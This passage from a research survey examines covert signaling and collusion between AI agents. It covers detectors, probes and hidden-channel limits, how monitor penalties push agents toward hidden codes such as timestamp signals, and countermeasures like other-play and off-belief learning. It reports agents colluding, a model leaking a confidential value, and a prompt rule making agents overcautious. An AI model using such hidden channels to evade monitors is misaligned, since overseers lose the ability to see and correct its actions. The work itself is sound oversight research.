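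A monitor that compares what the intended reader and an outsider learn from a message can miss a signal that both can read. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications and then decide each one from its summary. In their data, the right decision depended on the applicant's nationality. They trained the model to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones, and penalized any mention of nationality. An untrained model that read the summaries matched the trained one, predicting the decision with 88 percent accuracy. The tone carried useful information, but their measure of hidden signaling showed no advantage for the trained model.

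They also list three practical conditions for this kind of test. The monitor must be able to capture and replay the signal, observe the response without real-world consequences, and see the effect before the test ends. A cleaned file usually meets the first two. A tool call that sends money would have to run against a simulated bank, and a signal that has no effect until next month would fail the third.

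### Detectors that read internal states

In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) built a detector for agents that pass each other numbers from inside the model instead of text. They tested it in a simulated auction where a cartel tried to keep bids low. The sender's internal state went straight into the receiver's input, and the public record showed only the bids. The detector checks, in order, whether the transferred state is unusual, whether it shifts the receiver's bids compared with a matched run without it, and whether it activates features that are rare in ordinary traffic.

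Kaur and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random collusive case above a random innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average AUROC was 0.993 when sender and receiver were the same model and 0.854 when they came from different model families. When the models were the same, the three separate checks averaged only 0.76, 0.81 and 0.78.

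These figures come from favorable conditions. The largest models had about 7 billion parameters. The researchers supplied one fixed code and told the receiver to infer the sender's intent from the private state. In some of the collusive cases, the cartel colluded in text, so the scores don't measure detection of the hidden channel alone. The detector also needed a matched run for each case it scored, which a live system may not have. A high score also doesn't mean that the detector found serious harm. With the model Vicuna-7B, the AUROC was 0.994 although the code hardly changed the auction's revenue.

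In a further test with up to 100 bidders, only hidden-channel cases counted as collusive. The matched comparison alone ranked the cases perfectly in all eight settings, while the check for unusual states scored between 0.5 and 0.67. Each setting had at most 12 groups of test cases, but the results suggest that detection depended mostly on the intervention. This is encouraging for monitors of ordinary pipelines because they can compare matched runs without seeing inside a model.

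Rose and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of agents told to collude in committee votes. They then tested the probes on other tasks. In one, a card counter at a blackjack table used innocent-sounding talk to tell a partner how to bet. The best method for each of four open-weight models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Claude Sonnet, reading the transcripts after seeing a few examples of the committee data, caught 11 of the 20 colluding runs.

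The probes did worse on tasks that differed from the committee votes in other ways, such as sabotaging a code review or slanting a news story. With a threshold that allowed one false alarm per 100 honest runs, the best method caught 38 percent of the collusion. If one run in 1,000 involved collusion, only about one alarm in 27 would be real.

Rose and colleagues also tested agents that had no instructions to collude. Pairs of agents reviewed each other's work, but a bug kept them from seeing enough of it to judge, and they sometimes approved it anyway. The five detection methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73. Only 2 of the 229 rounds labeled collusive contained any stated reasoning about collusion, and the researchers say the agents may simply have judged badly. The low scores could therefore reflect weak detectors, uncertain labels or both. The researchers' working definition of collusion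 doesn't require that communication caused the harmful actions, because showing that takes counterfactual runs.

They argue that no single detector is likely to be best in every case. If agents collude rarely but leave strong evidence, the monitor should use the highest score over time. If they collude constantly but leave weak evidence, it should add the scores up. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) adds that a detector shouldn't assume a known code, and that researchers should test it against an adversary that adapts to it. By that standard, detectors' high scores on fixed codes are provisional. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, still seeks methods that can find unwanted coordination from partial records of what agents do and say.

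### When oversight changes the incentive

A monitor can also change the team's best policy. If the handoff note gains a field for reporting bad shops, using it gives the team a payoff of 1, compared with 1 − c/2 for the second pass, so the team reports bad shops openly.

Suppose an overseer who dislikes side remarks between subagents subtracts p from the team's payoff each time the note reports a bad shop. Half the files are bad, so the team averages 1 − p/2 with the note. If c is below 1, the second pass is better once p exceeds c. With c = 0.2, the note is still better at a penalty of 0.1, by 0.95 to 0.9, but the second pass is better at a penalty of 0.3, by 0.9 to 0.85. The larger penalty therefore lowers the team's payoff from 1 to 0.9 and moves the message from a note anyone could read to a timestamp.

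At this point the team uses the timestamp only because the overseer doesn't penalize it. Suppose that the overseer also charges p whenever it recognizes a second pass as a signal, which it does with probability d. The pass then earns 1 − (c + dp)/2, and it beats the note when

c < (1 − d)p.

The team's payoff now rises as the monitor recognizes fewer signals (as d falls), so the best strategy includes hiding them, even though the agents' only goal is still an accurate forecast. Training on the score can teach the agents to hide signals without any of them thinking about the monitor. If the monitor recognizes every signal (d = 1), the pass never gives the team a higher payoff than the note.

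In Denamganaï's formal model of collusion, the two agents are rewarded when the receiver acts on the private information and penalized when a monitor flags their exchange. The single models that learned to disguise their written reasoning did so under a similar penalty.

The monitor's reward also affects what it reports. Suppose a developer trains the monitor along with the pipeline and rewards it for the quality of the forecast. If reporting a useful signal would lead the developer to block it, the monitor gets more reward by not reporting it. The monitor is then another member of the team, because it shares the agents' objective and has information of its own. To avoid this, the monitor's reward has to depend on whether its reports are correct, not on how well the agents do.

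*Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists preventing collusion between agents and their monitoring system as an open problem. It also includes the question of how independent AI models must be for one to check another. Anwar and colleagues found that monitors built on GPT-4.1 could partly read enciphered reasoning from a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, and did so better than monitors built on the newer GPT-5. A monitor closely related to the agents may therefore understand them better, but developers have less reason to assume that it is independent of the agents.

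### A limit on hidden messages

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) proves a limit called the square-root law. The law covers a normally silent sender on a channel with random Gaussian noise, where a watcher tries to tell whether the sender is transmitting at all. If the sender has n chances to transmit, the number of bits it can reliably send undetected grows no faster than √n. If it tries to send more, then as n grows, either the watcher becomes almost certain to detect it or the receiver can't decode the message reliably. Four times as many chances allow only about twice as many hidden bits, so the number of bits per chance falls toward zero.

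*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) extends the law to a broad class of channels with a finite set of inputs and shows that it fails when some mixture of active inputs looks exactly like silence to the watcher. The number of hidden bits can then grow in proportion to n.

The free second pass shows why this exception matters. Suppose the monitor sees only exact timestamps. If ordinary subagents never run a second pass, the first one A runs gives it away. If they run one on half their files at random, the monitor can't tell A's coded log from theirs, and A can convey one bit per file indefinitely. The square-root law applies between these extremes, where the monitor knows the normal behavior and noise partly obscures departures from it.

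The normal behavior of language-model agents is usually unknown. Anwar and colleagues point out that collecting a sample of innocent reasoning requires already knowing which reasoning is innocent, and that ordinary reasoning varies widely between models. The law therefore doesn't give a safe number of bits for a real pipeline. It also assumes a watcher who sees only the channel. A monitor with access to A's information, or one that can change A's actions and watch B, has evidence the law doesn't account for.

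### Why few bits can still do harm

An overseer who can't find every signal might instead try to limit how many bits get through. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that this need not limit the harm. He starts from a problem Butler Lampson described in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which then sends a bill to the program's owner. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill. Lampson suggested reducing the capacity of any such channel that designers couldn't remove.

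An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a record, but a strategic agent can choose what to leak. If the agent and the receiver share enough background knowledge, both may recognize which fact matters most without discussing it, so the agent has to send only that fact. Suppose that a medical record contains a million bits and the damaging fact is whether the patient has a particular diagnosis. Leaking that one bit may cause most of the harm that leaking the whole record would. If one patient in 100 has the diagnosis, the answer has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits.

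According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on leaked bits supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three further conditions holds:

- The sender isn't strategic.
- The agents lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The last condition is often easy to meet when harm requires a large part of the record, as with a stolen design or a long document, but very hard when a single yes or no is enough to cause harm.

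One objection is that this signaling is just compression, with the agents' shared knowledge acting as a codebook. Schroeder de Witt accepts the description but says that what matters is how the agents choose which information to keep. A second objection is that researchers already measure leaks by their value to an attacker instead of by counting bits. He acknowledges this work but says that in its models the researcher specifies in advance what the attacker values, whereas strategic agents can pick the most consequential fact themselves. This narrower claim makes the theory less new, but the warning still applies to designers who treat a low bit rate as proof of safety.

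The argument also depends on the agents' goals. In the sales pipeline, A's one bit greatly helps a team whose goal the user shares. Such efficient signaling becomes dangerous when the agents' goal conflicts with the interests of the person whose data they hold. Schroeder de Witt doesn't report an experiment in which agents chose and leaked the most harmful fact, so we don't know how often they would.

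Better models might also make better monitors. Schroeder de Witt replies that they would mostly help with monitoring and reducing channel capacity, while the agents get better at turning a small message into a harmful result. His reply is stronger against monitors that count bits or judge how messages look than against intervention tests, which measure how the receiver's decisions change. He says detecting such effects can help only if they become visible in time to prevent the harm.

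## Which designs remove the reason to signal?

A team has a reason to signal only when all five conditions hold, so breaking any one of them removes the reason. Designers can change what each agent knows, what it can say openly, how freely it can act and what others see of its actions. They can rarely change whether the receiver could use the information, because that depends on the task. They can also use training to keep agents from settling on a code, or allow codes and require the agents to explain them.

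### Sharing what the sender knows

If subagent B receives all the information subagent A had when A cleaned the sales file, A has nothing left to signal to B. The team is then partially nested. Subagents that work on unrelated files don't have to share anything.

The main drawback of having every subagent read every document is the extra reading. If eight researcher subagents each read 50 different documents, the team does 400 readings. If each subagent reads all 400, the total rises to 3,200, and the team loses most of the benefit of splitting the work. A malicious instruction hidden in one document would also reach all eight subagents.

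If B should never learn something, such as a patient's diagnosis, the designer can withhold it from A instead of sharing it with B. A subagent that only checks the dates in a medical record doesn't need to see the diagnosis, and it can't signal a diagnosis it hasn't seen. This works only when A can do its job without the information.

### Giving agents a fast, readable channel

An explicit channel removes the need to signal through actions if it delivers everything the receiver needs in time. In *Convexity of optimal control over networks with delays and arbitrary topology* (2010), Rotkowitz, Cogill and Lall studied networks in which controllers send each other messages and affect each other's systems, both after a delay. They assumed that relaying a message through a third controller is never faster than sending it directly, since engineers would otherwise use the relay. They proved that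 if messages between every pair travel at least as fast as the effects of actions, finding the best linear controllers is a convex problem, so a search that only moves downhill reaches the best design.

The exact condition behind this result shows the connection with signaling:

t_ki + p_ij + t_jl ≥ t_kl, for all i, j, k and l.

Here t_kl is how long controller k must wait to use what l observed, and p_ij is how long an action by j takes to affect what i observes. The left side is the time information from l takes to reach k through an action: l sends a message to j, j's action affects what i observes, and i sends a message to k. The right side is the time a direct message takes. When the condition holds, signaling never delivers information sooner than a direct message. Computing time makes the condition easier to meet, because j has to process the information before acting on it.

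Suppose A's note reaches B in two seconds and the cleaned file takes a minute. B then knows about the bad shop before it opens the file. If a monitor holds every note for five minutes but releases files immediately, the file arrives first, and A has a reason to put the news in the file. A monitor that delays messages for review should therefore hold the files too. When a network's delays fail the condition, designers can calculate the smallest changes to the delays that would satisfy it. *On the Nearest Quadratically Invariant Information Constraint* (2011) shows that this calculation is itself a convex problem.

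Rotkowitz and colleagues' theorem covers only linear controllers, so it doesn't rule out a better nonlinear code. Grover and Sahai (2010) go further in *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control*, concluding from earlier work by Yu-Chi Ho and T. Chang that signaling has no advantage if the explicit channel is fast enough, noiseless and unlimited in capacity. John Doyle questioned whether Witsenhausen's problem matters when such channels are available, since engineers can usually connect two controllers directly. *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* (2010) replies that no real channel has infinite capacity or perfect reliability.

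### Why a narrow channel doesn't end signaling

Grover and Sahai added a noiseless channel with a fixed number of bits to Witsenhausen's problem. Their strategy, called binning, uses the channel only for information about the state that the second controller can't get from its own noisy reading. This works better than sending a rough description of the state, because the controller can already get a rough idea from that reading.

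Suppose the first controller moves the state to the nearest whole number. The whole numbers have four repeating colors: 0 is red, 1 blue, 2 green, 3 yellow, 4 red again, and so on. The channel carries two bits, enough to name a color. If the state is 5.3, the first controller moves it to 5 and sends "blue". The second controller reads 6.4 because of noise. It would guess 6 from the reading alone, but the nearest blue number is 5, so it correctly guesses 5.

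Numbers of the same color are 4 apart, so this works whenever the noise is smaller than 2. Without the channel, the first controller would have to space its levels 4 apart to tolerate the same noise. If states are spread evenly between levels, the average squared correction would then be 1.33 instead of 0.083, sixteen times as much. Each extra bit on the channel doubles the number of colors and cuts the average squared correction by a factor of four. The first controller still signals through the state, but this matters less as the channel gains bits.

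A monitor that reads only the explicit channel learns very little from this plan, because "blue" could mean 1, 5, 9 or any other blue number. The same thing could happen in the sales pipeline. If any one of eight shops may be bad and the handoff note has a field with four options, A can use the field to name a pair of shops, then show which one it means by making or skipping a second pass over the file. The note is readable and accurate, but a monitor that reads only the note can't tell which of the two shops is bad. A field with eight options would let A name the shop in the note, which removes the reason to signal with a second pass.

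Binning can outperform the earlier plan, which duplicated information across the two channels, by an arbitrarily large factor. Grover and Sahai also proved that, in a version with long lists of states, combining binning with simpler plans comes within a factor of 64 of the lowest possible cost. Numerical calculations put the factor below 8. For a single state, their guarantee weakens without limit as the channel widens. The best plans they found use both channels, but they haven't shown that the optimal plan must.

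### Paying agents to use a sanctioned board

Agents may not use a readable channel if it takes more effort than a signal. A proposal posted on an online forum in 2026 would give agents a sanctioned message board and a small reward for using it. It is untested, but the one-bit example shows how it might work. Let a post about a bad shop cost m to write and earn a reward r, and let a second pass cost c. Half the files are bad, so the board gives the team 1 − (m − r)/2 and the second pass gives 1 − c/2. The board is better when

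m − r < c.

With m = 0.3, c = 0.2 and no reward, the team prefers the second pass, which has a payoff of 0.9, to the board, which has a payoff of 0.85. A reward of 0.15 raises the board's payoff to 0.925, so the team prefers the board.

The reward has to be small, because once r exceeds m, the team gains from every post and has a reason to fill the board with useless ones. Even a small reward doesn't make signaling less attractive if the second pass doesn't lower the team's score, because the team can collect the reward for filler posts and keep sending the real message through timestamps. To prevent this, the developer would have to reward posts for telling a reader what B learned from A, which is much harder to measure than whether A posted.

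Agents that want to hide something from their overseers would still have a reason to keep it off the board, and so would cooperative agents if the overseers punished what they read there. Agents could also use the wording of their posts as a new place to hide a code. The proposal is most promising for teams that signal only because plain reporting is inconvenient.

### Taking away slack

If software sorts the columns of A's file alphabetically before B sees it, A can no longer use their order to send a message. Fixed column names and standard timestamps remove other ways to signal. When no standard choice exists, a program outside A can pick at random among equally good options. The program must also generate the options, because otherwise A could list only the one it wants B to see.

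A program may not recognize that one option is better in a particular case, which makes the work worse. Fixed formats can also give agents a reason to signal. In the sales pipeline, A had a reason because the note's fixed fields gave it no way to report a bad shop. Fixing the format of the files and leaving free text in the note is therefore safer. Rewording that text may not prevent a code, since new pairs in Dineen and colleagues' experiment learned to signal even when their text was reworded.

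Agents playing the card game Hanabi can work around a blocked code. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) studied agents at the fifth level of off-belief learning. These agents usually treat a color hint as an instruction to play the card. Stopping them from playing the card immediately after such a hint lowered their average score from 24.10 to 22.07, but they often played it a turn later instead, and the code kept most of its meaning. Banning plays of any card known only by its color lowered the score by 5.77 points and nearly eliminated the code.

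They also blocked eight conventions separately and then all together. The separate losses added up to 0.77 points, but the loss from blocking all eight at once was 1.84. A designer who blocks one convention at a time will therefore underestimate the total loss. Even with all eight blocked, two-thirds of the gap between the plays' apparent risk and their actual failures remained. Retraining might reduce the loss, since these agents had no chance to adapt, but it might also let them find new codes.

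### Training with relabeled partners

Other methods leave the agents free to act but try to keep them from learning arbitrary codes. In other-play, an agent trains with a partner that may see equivalent parts of the task under different labels. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game in which two players score only if they choose the same one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine, but agents from separate training runs rarely settle on the same one, so they average about 0.11 when paired. Other-play treats the nine as interchangeable, so the agents learn to choose the lever worth 0.9.

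In the one-bit example, other-play would swap "bad" and "sound" for one agent half the time. Signaling would then earn 1/2 − c/2, less than the 1/2 the team gets without it, so the agents would stop. But the swap leaves the task unchanged only because bad and sound files are equally common. If one file in ten is bad and the second pass reduces the reward, "pass means bad" loses less reward than "pass means sound". The two codes are then no longer equivalent, so other-play lets the agents keep the better one. Real pipelines probably have many such differences.

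The same weakness appeared in Hanabi, where the researchers relabeled only the card colors. One of their agents still used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card." Other-play also requires a list of the task's symmetries, which are computationally hard to find (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022, *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*).

### Reading actions as if they carried no code

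At its first level, off-belief learning trains an agent to act as if its partner's past moves had been random, while still expecting sensible moves in the future. During training, a program replaces the hidden cards with others that fit the literal hints and scores the agent's move in the substituted game. The agent therefore gains nothing from reading extra meaning into a hint.

In the one-bit example, B would see the second pass and still consider bad figures as likely as before. A would then have no reason to run it, even if bad files were rare. A could still give up some reward to show B the raw records, because their meaning doesn't depend on a code. In the game with the cat and dog, agents trained this way remove the wall for a guaranteed 5 instead of using the light to try for 10. A monitor that sees the same evidence can understand it without a codebook.

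The Hanabi scores, out of a maximum of 25, show how much performance is lost with each method. Hu and colleagues used a different network in their off-belief work, so the first two rows aren't strictly comparable with the others.

| Training | With a copy of itself | With a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| The same, with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
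| Other-play on the later network | 24.14 | 21.77 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

Other-play barely lowered scores when agents played with copies of themselves, partly because it left some codes in place. First-level off-belief agents scored about 3.2 points lower than other-play agents on the same network, which is a rough estimate of the points lost by giving up conventions. The higher levels recover those points by bringing conventions back. Because each level builds on the one below, separately trained agents arrive at similar conventions. A monitor with access to the lower-level agent could in principle work them out too.

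Later methods have mostly tried to make agents compatible without losing many points. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extended other-play to learned symmetries, and its agents scored about 23.6 in Hanabi with partners relabeled by those symmetries. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, under idealized conditions, a large enough reward for varied actions leads every training run to the same policy. Its method set a new record for Hanabi agents from separate training runs playing together. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) found that other-play agents still worked together when their training programs differed in detail, though it tested only one game.

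All this research aims at agents that can cooperate with strangers. A code that strangers can read is probably easier for a monitor to learn, but none of these papers tested that.

### Telling language models to avoid arbitrary codes

For language models, Hayler and colleagues replaced special training with a rule in the prompt that told agents not to rely on a signaling convention they could swap for an equivalent one. With the rule, agents in the cat-and-dog game consistently removed the wall. The rule reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2. But it also made agents too cautious. They kept choosing the safe option in games where they needed to build a convention as they played.

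The rule helped in the cat-and-dog game because an arbitrary code was unlikely to work with an unfamiliar partner. In a pipeline where a code improves the result, the same rule would conflict with the team's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in Dineen and colleagues' experiment despite being told to keep the value confidential, which suggests that instructions alone may not be enough.

Agents may be less likely to try codes when they are uncertain about their partner. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 percent of trials, but in only about 5 percent when Hayler and colleagues told it that Bob was an identical copy. It then turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so it took the risk of signaling without conveying anything. Mixing models, or not telling agents who their partners are, could reduce attempts to signal but would also make useful coordination harder.

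### Penalizing the information itself

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent, Alice, whose actions could reveal a private goal G to an observer, Bob. She maximized

E[reward] + βI(A; G | S),

where A is her action and S her current state. The second term measures how much her action reveals about the goal. A positive β rewards her for revealing it, and a negative β rewards her for hiding it. Alice needs no model of Bob, because if all her observable behavior is independent of the goal, no observer can do better than chance.

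On a small grid with goals in the two top corners, an Alice trained to hide her goal walked straight up for as long as she could before turning. She lost nothing by doing this, and Bob took about 30 percent longer to reach the goal than when she was trained to reveal it. In another game, she needed a key to open one of two doors. In about half of the training runs, she learned to take a longer route to a master key that didn't reveal which door she wanted.

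A developer could use a negative β to keep a subagent from revealing a patient's diagnosis through its actions. This would penalize even codes that a monitor doesn't know, which a penalty for recognized signals would miss. But it would also discourage honest work. If A deletes invented rows, the deletions reveal that the figures were bad, so A would have to leave some of those rows in place.

The penalty must also cover the whole record of A's behavior. Suppose A makes one choice by flipping a coin, then repeats that choice if the figures are sound and reverses it if they are bad. Each choice looks random on its own, but B can compare the two and learn whether the figures are sound. An agent with memory could use this code and avoid a penalty that applies only to single actions.

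### Allowing codes but requiring an explanation

The laws of contract bridge let partners agree that a bid means more than it seems to, but require them to disclose their agreements to the opponents. They also forbid partners from agreeing to pass information in other ways, such as by pausing. Under a similar rule, AI teams would still have a reason to signal, but they would have to tell the monitor what their signals mean. In the one-bit example, the team does just as well when it discloses this.

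Human Hanabi players provide some evidence that disclosed codes can work well. Many of the players that Fukushima and Puphal studied belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions. In one convention, a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different card. Based on the hints' literal meaning alone, playing an unhinted card right after a color hint to another card had a 69.6 percent chance of failure, but only 5.7 percent of these plays failed. None of the off-belief agents had learned to use such hints to the same extent as the human players.

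An AI team may find it harder to explain its codes. Agents that learn a code through training may have no description of it in words. Language models can describe their codes, but the descriptions may be wrong. In Hayler and colleagues' experiments, models presented an arbitrary convention as the natural one and then failed to use it consistently. Outsiders can recover part of a code by watching. Fukushima and Puphal sorted plays by context, then tested their categories on games they hadn't used to build them. The categories explained 57 percent of the variation in how the fifth-level agents' results differed from the literal odds.

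A monitor can check an explanation by using it. If A says that a second pass means bad figures, the monitor should be able to identify bad files from the timestamps as well as B can. If B still learns more from A's actions than the monitor does, the explanation is incomplete. The monitor may also need facts. Suppose the meaning of a second pass reverses whenever a number that only A and B can see is odd. Even if the team disclosed this rule in full, the monitor couldn't read the message without the number.
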